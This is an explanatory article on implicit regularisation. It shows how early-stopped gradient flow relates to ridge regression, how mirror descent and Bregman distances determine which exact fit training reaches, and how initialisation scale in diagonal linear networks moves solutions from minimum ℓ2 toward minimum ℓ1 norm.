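# How the path of training selects simple solutions: early stopping, gradient flow and inverse scale space flows

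## What does it mean for training, rather than a penalty, to choose a solution?

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match a set of examples. A model with more parameters than examples can usually match them exactly in infinitely many ways, and these solutions can give different outputs for any input outside the training set. Practitioners often choose among them by explicit regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity to the training objective. But training without a penalty also ends at one particular set of parameters, which depends on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the starting point, and how the parameters enter the model's formula. Researchers call the resulting tendency to reach some solutions rather than others implicit bias, or implicit regularisation.

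Training "chooses" a solution only in a loose sense. Gradient descent, the basic optimiser, follows the slope of the error downhill from its starting point without ever comparing candidate solutions. Any simplicity in the solution it reaches is a by-product of the path it took. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) make this point about linear models, where gradient descent finds solutions with a small norm even though nobody designed it to do so.

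### One equation in two unknowns

A linear model is enough to see how this happens. Each training example is a row of a data matrix X, the targets form a vector y, and the coefficients β give the predictions Xβ. The training loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(β) = ½‖Xβ − y‖²

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, also called the ℓ2 norm. Suppose there is a single example, with inputs 2 and 1 and target 2. Then L(β) = ½(2β₁ + β₂ − 2)², and the loss at β = (0, 0) is 2.

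This model is overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly in many ways. Its two coefficients only have to satisfy one equation, 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. An interpolating solution is a parameter setting that fits every training example exactly. In the (β₁, β₂) plane, the interpolating solutions form an infinite straight line that crosses the axes at (1, 0) and (0, 2) and also passes through (−1, 4) and (10, −18). All four points have zero training loss, but for a new example with inputs 0 and 1, they predict 0, 2, 4 and −18.

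The point on the line with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.8, 0.4), where a circle growing outwards from the origin first touches the line. The point with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values |β₁| + |β₂|, is (1, 0). Points of equal ℓ1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and a growing diamond first meets the line at a corner. One coefficient is zero there, which is why a small ℓ1 norm and sparsity (few nonzero coefficients) so often go together.

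| Exact fit | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 1.2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Ridge and lasso are the standard penalties built on these two norms. Ridge regression, called Tikhonov regularisation in the literature on inverse problems, minimises L(β) + ½λ‖β‖₂², where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5, the ridge solution of the example is (0.4, 0.2). The lasso minimises L(β) + λ‖β‖₁, and with λ = 1 its solution is (0.75, 0). Both solutions leave some error in the fit in exchange for a smaller norm. As λ falls towards zero, the ridge solution approaches (0.8, 0.4) and the lasso solution approaches (1, 0). The solutions for all values of λ form the regularisation path.

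### Reaching an exact fit without a penalty

Gradient descent repeats the update β ← β − η∇L(β), where η is the step size and ∇L(β) = Xᵀ(Xβ − y) is the gradient of the loss. Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the example gives (0.4, 0.2), then (0.6, 0.3), then (0.7, 0.35). Each step closes half of the remaining gap, and the limit is (0.8, 0.4), the exact fit that ridge approaches as its penalty vanishes. The calculation doesn't use λ. Gradient descent reaches this fit because every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), which is at right angles to the line of exact fits, so the path goes straight to the nearest point on the line.

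The solution also depends on where training starts. From (0, 1), the same procedure arrives at (0.4, 1.2), the exact fit nearest to (0, 1). Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that, for linear regression in general, training ends at the minimiser of the loss closest to the initialisation in ℓ2 distance. Starting at zero therefore gives the smallest-norm solution.

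Theorists often let the step size shrink to nothing, which turns the sequence of steps into a continuous path in time called gradient flow:

dβ/dt = −∇L(β) = Xᵀ(y − Xβ)

In the example, the path starting from zero is exactly β(t) = (1 − e^(−5t)) · (0.8, 0.4). Gradient descent approximates this curve numerically, with k steps of size η corresponding to time t = kη. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) take this approach in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* because continuous-time least squares has a closed-form solution at every t. They divide the loss by the number of examples n, so a time t in their paper corresponds to t/n in the notation here, and a ridge penalty λ to nλ.

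Early stopping means using the parameters reached at a finite time, before training has fully minimised the loss. Stopping the example at t = 0.2 gives roughly (0.51, 0.25), which predicts 1.26 where the target is 2 and leaves a loss of 0.27. In practice, people usually set aside part of the data as a validation set and end training when performance on it stops improving. Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues (2025) note in *EarlyStopping* that most major machine learning libraries, such as PyTorch, Keras and scikit-learn, include this rule, although it has few theoretical guarantees.

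### Where training ends and where it stands when stopped

People use "implicit regularisation" for two different effects. One is the selection of an exact fit when training runs to the end. The other is the difference between that fit and the parameters at an earlier point in training. *Iterative regularization for convex regularizers* (Molinari, Massias and colleagues, 2020) opens with a similar division between two requirements: a learning method has to select one solution when several exist and remain stable when the data contain noise.

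Early stopping and selection can each have an effect without the other. Take one coefficient and one equation, 2β = 2. The only exact fit is β = 1, so every method that minimises the loss, including gradient flow, must end there, and there is nothing to select. Stopping early still matters, because the flow from zero follows β(t) = 1 − e^(−4t) and an early stop leaves a smaller coefficient. A smaller coefficient can be better when the data are noisy. Ziebell and colleagues split the expected error of a stopped estimate into an approximation error, which usually falls as the iterations continue, and a noise error, which grows. The best time to stop balances the two. Selection can occur even without early stopping. In the two-coefficient example, the runs from (0, 0) and (0, 1) both reach zero loss but finish at different fits.

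When both effects are present, the path also limits which solutions early stopping can reach. Gradient flow from zero stays on the segment between (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.4), which is also the segment that the ridge path covers. Stopping sooner gives a smaller ℓ2 norm, but it never gives (1, 0) or any other point with β₂ = 0 except the start. Getting a sparse solution therefore requires changing the optimiser or the model's parameterisation.

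### Simple by which measure?

"Simple" has several meanings in this subject. The point (0.8, 0.4) is the simplest exact fit by ℓ2 norm, but (1, 0) has a smaller ℓ1 norm. The points (1, 0) and (0, 2) are equally sparse, but the second is twice as large. For models whose parameters form a matrix, simplicity can also mean low rank, where rank is the number of independent rows. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has no zero entries, but its rank is one because the second row is double the first.

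An optimiser can favour low values of one measure of simplicity without favouring low values of another. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) studies several optimisers on underdetermined linear regression, and starts from the premise that changing the algorithm, or even one of its settings, can change the implicit bias. The model's parameterisation also matters. Vardi's survey describes a bias towards sparse predictors in diagonal linear networks, where each coefficient is a product of separately trained weights. The claim that training favours simple solutions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure of simplicity, the optimiser and the parameterisation.

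A preference for small norms does not guarantee good predictions either. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, the preference helps if a small-norm solution describes reality. With random labels, the only exact fits have a large norm, and the fitted model fails on new data.

Optimisers suited to the ℓ1 norm need two more definitions, because |β| has a kink at zero and therefore no ordinary slope there. A subgradient of a convex function J at a point u is any vector p for which the tangent with slope p stays on or below the function:

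J(v) ≥ J(u) + ⟨p, v − u⟩ for every v

Here ⟨p, v − u⟩ is the inner product of p and v − u. For J(β) = |β|, the subgradient is 1 at any positive β and −1 at any negative β. At zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient.

The Bregman distance is the height of the function above such a tangent. Burger (2015), in *Bregman Distances in Inverse Problems and Partial Differential Equations*, defines it as

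D(v, u) = J(v) − J(u) − ⟨p, v − u⟩

where p is a subgradient of J at u. With J(β) = ½‖β‖² the formula reduces to ½‖v − u‖², half the ordinary squared distance. The ℓ1 norm behaves less like a ruler. For J(β) = |β| and a tangent drawn at u = 1, the Bregman distance to v = 3 is zero, because the tangent and the function coincide on the whole positive side. The distance to v = −2 is 4. At u = 0 the answer depends on which subgradient one uses: to v = 2 it is 1 if p = 0.5, and 0 if p = 1.

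The Bregman distance between the iterates and the solution can be small even when the two are far apart. In a sparse recovery experiment by Molinari and colleagues, it quickly dropped to numerical zero because the signs of the coefficients already agreed, although their values were still far from final. Bregman distance is still the natural measure for flows built on the ℓ1 norm, including inverse scale space flows, which grew out of image restoration.

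### From integral equations to deep networks

Early stopping is older than its use in neural networks. In 1951 Louis Landweber published an iteration for integral equations that arise in inverse problems, where one tries to recover a cause from indirect measurements of its effects. For least squares, it is gradient descent with a fixed step. Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, analysed how the iteration converges and how it responds to different components of the unknown, and Ali and colleagues trace early-stopped Landweber iterations back to that work. Stopping early is useful because, with noisy data, the iterates first improve and later become unstable. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) explains this behaviour, called semi-convergence, alongside stopping rules. In 1989 Morgan and Bourlard,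 in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, observed similar behaviour in small neural networks. On one synthetic task, a network with 128 hidden units went from 47.2% to 91.1% correct on its training data between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations, while its score on test data fell from 40.5% to 28.1%. *Approximate Computation and Implicit Regularization for Very Large-scale Data Analysis* (2012) applied the phrase "implicit regularization" to early stopping and other computational shortcuts in large-scale data analysis. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, then applied the idea to deep learning.

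Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with no explicit penalty. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to reach zero training error. The classical expectation was that larger networks would overfit, yet test error kept falling as the networks grew. Early stopping could not explain this, because the same thing happened when training ran to convergence. The result also did not seem to depend on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, since a conjugate gradient method using the full data behaved almost identically. Having ruled out these explanations, they suggested that optimisation was leading the networks to solutions of low complexity, perhaps of low norm, but said they did not know what the relevant measure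 of complexity was.

Two years later, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks easily fit training sets in which random labels had replaced the true ones, though their test error was then no better than chance. So the architecture alone was not preventing memorisation. The paper's example of an algorithm that regularises by itself was stochastic gradient descent, which converges to a solution with a small norm in linear models.

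*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rigorous theory as generally limited to shallow or linear networks, matrix factorisation, and idealised algorithms such as gradient flow. The researchers instead measure the implicit regularisation. If the parameters at the end of training minimised the loss plus some hidden penalty, the gradient of that penalty would cancel the gradient of the loss. They therefore fit a candidate penalty to the loss gradient and check how much of the gradient it explains. A good fit does not prove that the penalty would reproduce the trained model, so they also retrain with the estimated penalty and compare the results. On early-stopped gradient descent for least squares, the method recovered the quadratic weight penalty that theory predicts.

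## Why does stopping gradient flow early resemble a ridge penalty?

In the one-equation example, gradient flow from zero and the ridge path cover the same line segment. With more data, the two paths generally separate but stay close. Both shrink the exact fit along the same directions, with the most shrinkage where the training inputs vary least.

### The flow stays in the span of the data

Gradient flow moves the coefficients with velocity Xᵀ(y − Xβ). Multiplying Xᵀ by any vector gives a weighted sum of the rows of X, which are the training inputs. A path that starts at zero therefore stays in the span of the rows, the set of all their weighted sums. In the running example, the span is the line through the origin and (2, 1).

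Only one exact fit lies in the span. Suppose there were two, and call their difference d. Both fits make the same predictions on the training data, so Xd = 0, and d is at right angles to every row. But d is also a weighted sum of rows, so it is at right angles to itself and must be zero. Any other exact fit equals the one in the span plus a nonzero vector at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem it has a larger ℓ2 norm. Since the flow drives the loss to zero without leaving the span, it ends at the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

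The argument also holds for gradient descent with finite steps, provided they are small enough to converge, because each step adds a combination of rows. From any other starting point, the component of the start orthogonal to the span of the rows never changes. The run from (0, 1) therefore ended at (0.4, 1.2), which is the sum of its unchanged component (−0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.4).

### Strong directions come first

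We can describe the path's position at each moment by its components along the eigenvectors of XᵀX. Let v be a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue s, so that XᵀXv = sv. Then s = ‖Xv‖², the sum of the training inputs' squared components along v. We call a direction strong if s is large, meaning that the training inputs extend far along it, and weak if s is small.

Write c(t) for the component of β(t) along v, and c* for the same component of the minimum-norm exact fit. Multiplying the flow equation by vᵀ gives

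dc/dt = s(c* − c), and therefore c(t) = (1 − e^(−st)) c*

The gap along each direction shrinks independently at rate s. It halves in a time of about 0.69/s, so a direction with eigenvalue 10 converges a hundred times faster than one with eigenvalue 0.1. The loss is steeper along directions with large s because a small change in β there changes the training predictions a lot. If s = 0, the inputs have no component along v, and c stays at zero.

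Ridge regression treats each direction separately too. Setting the gradient of L(β) + ½λ‖β‖² to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)β = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and along v this becomes

c = s/(s + λ) · c*

In the running example, XᵀX has eigenvalue 5 along (2, 1) and 0 along (1, −2). The eigenvalue 5 gives the factor 1 − e^(−5t) in the flow's path. At t = 0.2 this factor is 0.63, while the ridge factor with λ = 5 is 0.50. The table compares the two factors for other eigenvalues at the same t and λ.

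| Eigenvalue s | Flow at t = 0.2 | Ridge at λ = 5 | Ridge penalty that would match the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 4.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 2.91 |
| 15 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.002 |

The last column comes from setting the two factors equal and solving for the penalty, which gives s/(e^(ts) − 1). No single λ matches the flow in every direction unless all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. But a penalty that varies with the direction does match it. Ali and colleagues prove that, for every t > 0, the flow from zero exactly solves the problem of minimising

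½‖Xβ − y‖² + ½βᵀQβ

where Q has the same eigenvectors as XᵀX, and its eigenvalues are the penalties s/(e^(ts) − 1). So a stopped flow is a penalised least-squares solution, with a penalty that depends on the data as well as on t. It charges most for weak directions and almost nothing for strong ones.

Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, extend this equivalence to gradient descent with almost any schedule of step sizes. If the steps are large, the matching penalty can be negative in some directions. The paper also shows that a single gradient descent step from zero gives exactly the ordinary ridge solution if the step size along each eigenvector is 1/(s + λ). This is impractical because it requires the eigenvectors, but it shows that the two methods differ only in how they treat different eigenvalues.

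### Why the penalty corresponds to 1/t

In weak directions the flow's factor is approximately st and the ridge factor is approximately s/λ, so the two agree when λ = 1/t. The relation becomes exact if the flow stops at a random time T drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. The average of the factor 1 − e^(−sT) is then s/(s + λ) for every s, so ridge is an average of early-stopped solutions. Building on an earlier observation by Ryan Tibshirani, Jolakoski (2026) derives this in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* from a flow that resets to zero at random times, at rate λ. The long-run average position of this flow is the ridge solution with penalty λ, although no single trajectory settles there.

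This also explains why the ridge column in the table never exceeds the flow column. The flow's progress slows over time, so stopping later than t = 1/λ raises the factor by less than stopping earlier by the same amount lowers it. Averaging over stopping times with mean 1/λ therefore gives a smaller factor than stopping at exactly t = 1/λ.

Gradient flow also separates strong from weak directions more sharply than ridge does. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 10 and 1, and we compare the methods when each has fitted 90% of the strong direction. Gradient flow reaches that point at t = 0.23, with 21% of the weak direction fitted. Ridge reaches it at λ = 1.11, with 47% of the weak direction fitted. Whether the sharper separation helps depends on which directions contain the signal and which contain mostly noise.

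### What the difference costs in accuracy

Ali and colleagues compare the errors of the two methods under a standard model. The targets are y = Xβ₀ + noise, where β₀ is the true coefficient vector and the noise terms are uncorrelated, with mean zero and common variance σ². The matrix X can be anything. The risk of an estimate is its expected squared distance from β₀. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s > 0, the risk of the flow is

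(v·β₀)² e^(−2st) + σ²(1 − e^(−st))²/s

The first term is squared bias, which comes from the signal that the flow has not fitted yet. The second is variance, which comes from the noise that it has fitted. The same formula holds for ridge with λ/(s + λ) in place of e^(−st).

With λ = 1/t, the flow's unfitted fraction e^(−st) is never larger than the ridge fraction 1/(1 + st), so neither is its bias. Its fitted fraction is larger than that of ridge by a factor of at most 1.2985, reached near st = 1.8. Variance scales with the square of the fitted fraction, so the flow's variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times that of ridge. The risk of gradient flow at time t is therefore at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge at λ = 1/t, for every t and every β₀.

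The same bound covers the error in predicting the noiseless targets at the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues could prove it only on average over β₀, assuming a distribution for β₀ that has mean zero and favours no direction. Under that assumption, the risk of gradient flow at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.22 times the risk of ridge with the best penalty. Ridge is never worse because, with the right λ, it is the optimal Bayesian estimate when the signal and noise are both Gaussian. The comparison is the same for other distributions, because both risks depend only on the means and variances of the signal and noise.

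In simulations the methods were much closer than these bounds guarantee. With 500 examples, 1,000 Gaussian inputs and equal signal and noise strength, the largest ratio along the path was 1.22, and the ratio between the two minima was 1.0036. When Ali and colleagues instead paired solutions with equal ℓ2 norm, the ratio never exceeded 1.005. They had no theory to explain this much closer match.

Ridge also outperforms early stopping in a classification model with partly random labels. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) proves that whenever stopping early helps in this model, the best ridge penalty gives strictly lower test error than the best stopping time. The model also assumes a signal with no preferred direction.

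In practice, though, people often try only a handful of settings. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2021), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, compare the methods when each has a fixed, finite set of settings and the signal is again random and without a preferred direction. Gradient descent with a constant step size does better if the eigenvalues of the data covariance fall slowly, as a power law with exponent below one, and ridge does better if they fall faster. With finitely many settings, ridge can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor, even though it is the best method when tuned perfectly.

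### When the signal has a preferred direction

The assumption of no preferred direction favours ridge. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) drop it in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*. They prove that for every ridge penalty λ ≥ 0, there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge. Excess risk is the expected squared prediction error on new inputs beyond the unavoidable noise. The constant does not depend on the number of examples or the number of inputs, but it may be larger than 1.69.

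The more general result needs assumptions about the inputs that the 1.69 bound does not. Once the inputs are rescaled to unit variance along the eigenvectors of their covariance, their components must be independent and have light tails. The true relation must be linear with mean-zero noise, the signal-to-noise ratio must be bounded, and the step size must be small enough for stable training. The proof also averages over the signs of the true coefficients, which Wu and colleagues regard as a technical convenience. The guarantee holds with probability approaching one exponentially fast as the number of examples grows.

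Ridge has no matching guarantee. Its risk can be polynomially worse than that of gradient descent, meaning that the ratio of the two grows as a power of the number of examples n. This can happen because, in a strong direction, the fraction of the signal left unfitted falls exponentially with st under gradient flow but only as 1/(1 + st) under ridge. At st = 10, the fractions are 0.00005 and 0.09. Ridge can remove this remaining bias only by lowering λ, which makes it fit more noise in the weak directions. If the signal lies mostly in strong directions, gradient descent can fit it almost completely and stop before fitting much of the noise.

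To measure the gap, Wu and colleagues study problems in which the eigenvalues μᵢ of the input covariance fall at least as fast as i^(−a), with a > 1. They also require the sum of wᵢ²μᵢ^(1−2r) to stay bounded, where wᵢ is the true coefficient along direction i and a larger r means the signal is more concentrated in the directions with large eigenvalues. Well-tuned gradient descent has an excess risk of order n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) for every r ≥ 0, and no method has a better worst-case rate. Ridge matches this rate up to r = 1 and then stops improving, an effect known as saturation. For a = 2 and r = 2, the rates are n^(−8/9) for gradient descent and n^(−4/5) for ridge. Ignoring constants, the ratio between them grows slowly, reaching about 3.4 at a million examples.

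### Using each example once

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can also make a single pass through the data, computing each step from one new example. Wu and colleagues find that neither one-pass SGD nor full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, always beats the other.

One-pass SGD has limited training time because it takes only n steps and stability limits the size of each one. It may therefore not get far enough along weak directions that contain part of the signal. For example, with a = 3 and r = 0.1, full-batch gradient descent achieves a rate of n^(−0.375), while one-pass SGD can do no better than roughly n^(−0.2) in the worst case.

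One-pass SGD can also outperform full-batch gradient descent, but this takes a special construction with n examples and d ≥ n² inputs. One useful input has variance n^(−0.9) and a true coefficient of n^(0.45), so it contributes a variance of 1 to the target. The other inputs have variance 1/d and no effect on the target. Full-batch gradient descent then has an excess risk of at least order n^(−0.2) at any stopping time, while one-pass SGD achieves order log(n)/n. This holds even without noise in the targets.

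The cause is the very large number of irrelevant inputs. Each training example has a nearly unique pattern of them, with a squared length of about 1. Full-batch gradient descent uses the same examples at every step and fits part of each target through these patterns. The useful input has a total squared size of only n × n^(−0.9) = n^(0.1) over the training set, so even an exact fit recovers only about n^(0.1)/(n^(0.1) + 1) of the true coefficient. In one-pass SGD, the patterns from earlier examples barely help predict the next one, so the prediction error keeps moving the useful coefficient towards its true value.

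This advantage appears only for extremely large n. At a million examples, n^(0.1) is about 4, and with the step sizes in the construction, one-pass SGD would still not have learned most of the coefficient. Wu and colleagues also show that full-batch gradient descent is never worse than one-pass SGD by more than a constant factor if the eigenvalues fall quickly and without large gaps, as they do when μᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1. That condition excludes the slowly decaying spectra that permit benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well.

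### Where a small norm is the wrong preference

Early stopping and ridge both rely on the signal being in the strong directions. Suppose there is a strong direction with eigenvalue 10 and a weak one with eigenvalue 0.1, the noise variance is 1, and the true coefficient is 3 in one direction and 0 in the other. If the signal is in the strong direction, stopping at t = 0.2 gives a risk of 0.24, compared with 10.1 for training to the end. If it is in the weak direction, stopping at the same time gives a risk of 8.7, only slightly below the 9 from not training at all. Even the best stopping time for this case, about 6.4, gives a risk of 4.8.

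Shrinking weak directions more than ridge does can make this problem worse. Jolakoski tested filters that do this, obtained by averaging the flow over less widely spread stopping times. In simulations with all the signal in two strong directions, the best of these filters had a test error of 2.25, against 2.32 for ridge. Discarding the weak directions altogether lowered the error to 2.13. Jolakoski expects ridge to do better when much of the signal lies in weak directions, but did not simulate that case.

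The units of the inputs also affect which directions are strong. In the running example, the minimum-norm fit draws 1.6 of the target value 2 from the first input and 0.4 from the second. If the second input is recorded in units ten times smaller, its value becomes 10 instead of 1. The minimum-norm fit then draws only 0.08 from the first input and 1.92 from the second, although the underlying measurements are the same. For this reason, practitioners usually standardise their inputs before using ridge, and the same precaution applies to early stopping.

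Neither early stopping nor the ridge penalty selects inputs. For t > 0, the flow's factor is positive in every direction with s > 0, so stopping early shrinks components without removing them. The eigenvectors also usually mix many inputs, so even a component close to zero does not give a coefficient of zero. This is why the flow in the running example never reached the sparse fit (1, 0).

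## How does the geometry of the optimiser decide which exact fit it reaches?

Gradient flow from zero does not reach the sparse fit (1, 0) in the running example because it adds multiples of the training input (2, 1) directly to the coefficients. A mirror flow adds multiples of (2, 1) to a transformed version of the coefficients, so the coefficients can follow a different path and end at a different exact fit.

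### Moving a gradient instead of the coefficients

The transformation comes from a potential φ, a smooth and strictly convex function of the coefficients. In a mirror flow, the gradient of the potential moves down the loss gradient:

d/dt ∇φ(β) = −∇L(β) = Xᵀ(y − Xβ)

If φ(β) = ½‖β‖², then ∇φ(β) is β itself and this is ordinary gradient flow. For other potentials, the chain rule gives

dβ/dt = −[∇²φ(β)]⁻¹ ∇L(β)

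where ∇²φ is the matrix of second derivatives. The coefficients move slowly in directions where the potential curves sharply and quickly where it is nearly flat. The step-by-step version, mirror descent, uses the update ∇φ(βₖ₊₁) = ∇φ(βₖ) − η∇L(βₖ).

For example, φ(β) = ½(β₁² + 4β₂²) curves four times as sharply along β₂ as along β₁. When training starts from zero, ∇φ(β) = (β₁, 4β₂) stays a multiple of (2, 1), so β stays a multiple of (2, 0.25). It therefore reaches an exact fit at about (0.94, 0.12), whereas gradient flow reaches one at (0.8, 0.4).

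### Why the flow ends at the nearest exact fit

If a mirror flow starts at β₀ and converges to an exact fit β∞, then β∞ is the exact fit β with the smallest Bregman distance D(β, β₀) from the start. In *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent*, Sun, Gatmiry and colleagues (2023) credit this result to *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* and to Azizan and Hassibi (2019). They trace the special case of gradient descent back to at least 1996.

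The proof extends the earlier argument about the span of the rows. Adding up the flow equation over the whole of training gives

∇φ(β∞) − ∇φ(β₀) = Xᵀν

where ν is the integral of the residual y − Xβ(t) over time. The total change in ∇φ(β) therefore lies in the span of the rows.

This equation is also the optimality condition for minimising D(β, β₀) subject to Xβ = y. The gradient of D(β, β₀) with respect to β is ∇φ(β) − ∇φ(β₀). At the minimum, this gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the fit exact, so it must lie in the span of the rows of X.

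To check that the condition is sufficient, take any other exact fit β. Expanding the definition of Bregman distance gives

D(β, β₀) = D(β, β∞) + D(β∞, β₀) + ⟨∇φ(β∞) − ∇φ(β₀), β − β∞⟩

The last term equals ⟨ν, X(β − β∞)⟩, which is zero because both fits make the same predictions on the training data. D(β, β∞) is positive because φ is strictly convex, so D(β, β₀) is larger than D(β∞, β₀). For φ(β) = ½‖β‖², this is Pythagoras' theorem again.

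If training starts at the minimum of φ, then ∇φ(β₀) = 0 and D(β, β₀) differs from φ(β) only by a constant, so the flow ends at the exact fit with the smallest φ. Adding φ to the loss as a vanishingly small penalty would have much the same effect, but here φ never appears in the loss.

The proof assumes that the flow converges to an exact fit. This is plausible because the distance D(β, β(t)) to every exact fit β shrinks at the rate 2L(β(t)), and so keeps shrinking until the loss reaches zero. A full convergence proof needs further conditions on φ. The result also holds for mirror descent with finite steps, provided it converges to an exact fit.

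The solution also depends on the loss. Squared error has one best output for each example, but the hinge loss, used in classification, is zero for every output beyond a threshold. With the hinge loss, the geometry alone does not determine the solution, because the step size can change it. In a three-point example from Sun and colleagues, gradient descent on the hinge loss starts from (−1, −2, −3) and ends at (1, 2, 1) with steps of size 2, but at (2, 1, 3) with steps of size 3.

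### Gradient flow on products of weights

Ordinary gradient flow can become a mirror flow when the coefficients are products of weights. The simplest example is the diagonal linear network, which writes β = u ∘ v, where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It can represent the same predictions as a linear model, but training adjusts u and v instead of β. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) starts with every uᵢ = √2·α and every vᵢ = 0, so the coefficients start at zero for any initialisation scale α.

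Gradient flow on the weights is

du/dt = −v ∘ ∇L(β) and dv/dt = −u ∘ ∇L(β)

By the product rule, each coefficient moves according to

dβᵢ/dt = −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) ∂L/∂βᵢ

Each coefficient therefore has its own learning rate, uᵢ² + vᵢ², which changes during training. The two weight equations also imply that uᵢ² − vᵢ² stays at its starting value, 2α². Since (uᵢ² + vᵢ²)² = (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)² + 4uᵢ²vᵢ², the learning rate equals 2√(βᵢ² + α⁴). It depends on the weights only through βᵢ, and dividing both sides by it gives

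d/dt [½ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²)] = −∂L/∂βᵢ

Here arcsinh is the inverse of sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. This is a mirror flow in which ∇φ has components ½ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²). Integrating them gives the potential, known as the hyperbolic entropy:

φ(β) = ½ Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²) − √(βᵢ² + α⁴) + α²]

The hyperbolic entropy φ is smallest at β = 0, where training starts, so if the network reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest φ. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues proved this in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) for a closely related model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights.

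In the running example, ∇φ(β) must be a multiple of (2, 1), so β₁ = α² sinh(2c) and β₂ = α² sinh(c) for some number c. The equation 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 determines c, and solving it for several values of α gives the following fits.

| α | Exact fit reached | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.800, 0.400) | 0.894 | 1.200 |
| 1 | (0.811, 0.379) | 0.895 | 1.189 |
| 0.1 | (0.965, 0.069) | 0.968 | 1.035 |
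| 0.01 | (0.996, 0.007) | 0.996 | 1.004 |

The data, the loss and the set of available predictions are the same in every row. Changing only the size of the initial weights moves the solution from nearly the minimum-ℓ2 fit to nearly the minimum-ℓ1 fit. But the second coefficient never becomes exactly zero, because that requires a potential with a kink at zero, as in an inverse scale space flow.

### The kernel and rich regimes

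The learning rate 2√(βᵢ² + α⁴) explains both ends of the table. When α² is much larger than the coefficients, every coefficient has a learning rate of about 2α², so the network follows ordinary gradient flow at a different speed. The potential is then approximately Σβᵢ²/(4α²), a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm.

When α² is much smaller than a coefficient, that coefficient's learning rate is about 2|βᵢ|. Larger coefficients learn faster, so an early lead tends to grow. For coefficients that are large compared with α², the potential is approximately

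φ(β) ≈ ln(1/α)·‖β‖₁ + ½ Σᵢ |βᵢ| (ln(2|βᵢ|) − 1)

As α approaches zero, the first term dominates and the network ends at the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

Woodworth and colleagues relate these two limits to a wider distinction between the kernel and rich regimes of neural network training. For small weight changes, a network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its predictions with respect to its weights. In the kernel regime, these features barely change, so the same linear model approximates the network throughout training. In the rich regime, the features change substantially, and the network can favour solutions that no fixed set of features would.

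The relative sizes of the initial weights affect which exact fit training reaches, except in the rich limit (small α), where training minimises the ordinary ℓ1 norm regardless of those sizes. In the large-α limit, if the initial weights differ between coefficients, training minimises a weighted ℓ2 norm that penalises coefficients with larger initial weights less.

The regime can greatly affect how much data the network needs. Woodworth and colleagues consider regression with d independent Gaussian inputs, of which only r affect the target, and a small amount of noise. In the rich limit, on the order of r log d examples are enough for good predictions. In the kernel regime, good predictions require on the order of d examples, although the network fits the training data perfectly with fewer. If 5 of 1,000 inputs are relevant, this is roughly 35 examples in the rich limit and 1,000 in the kernel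 regime, ignoring constants.

They also found a difference between the regimes in a nonlinear network with 5,000 hidden units trained on MNIST. They multiplied a standard random initialisation by different factors, and every network reached 100% training accuracy. Test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, which keeps the features fixed, gave 2.7%.

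### How small the initial weights must be

The ℓ1 limit is hard to reach because α enters the approximate potential only through ln(1/α). Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the weight on the ℓ1 norm and leaves the other term unchanged. The relative difference between the potential and a multiple of the ℓ1 norm therefore shrinks like 1/ln(1/α), and making it ten times smaller means replacing α with roughly α¹⁰.

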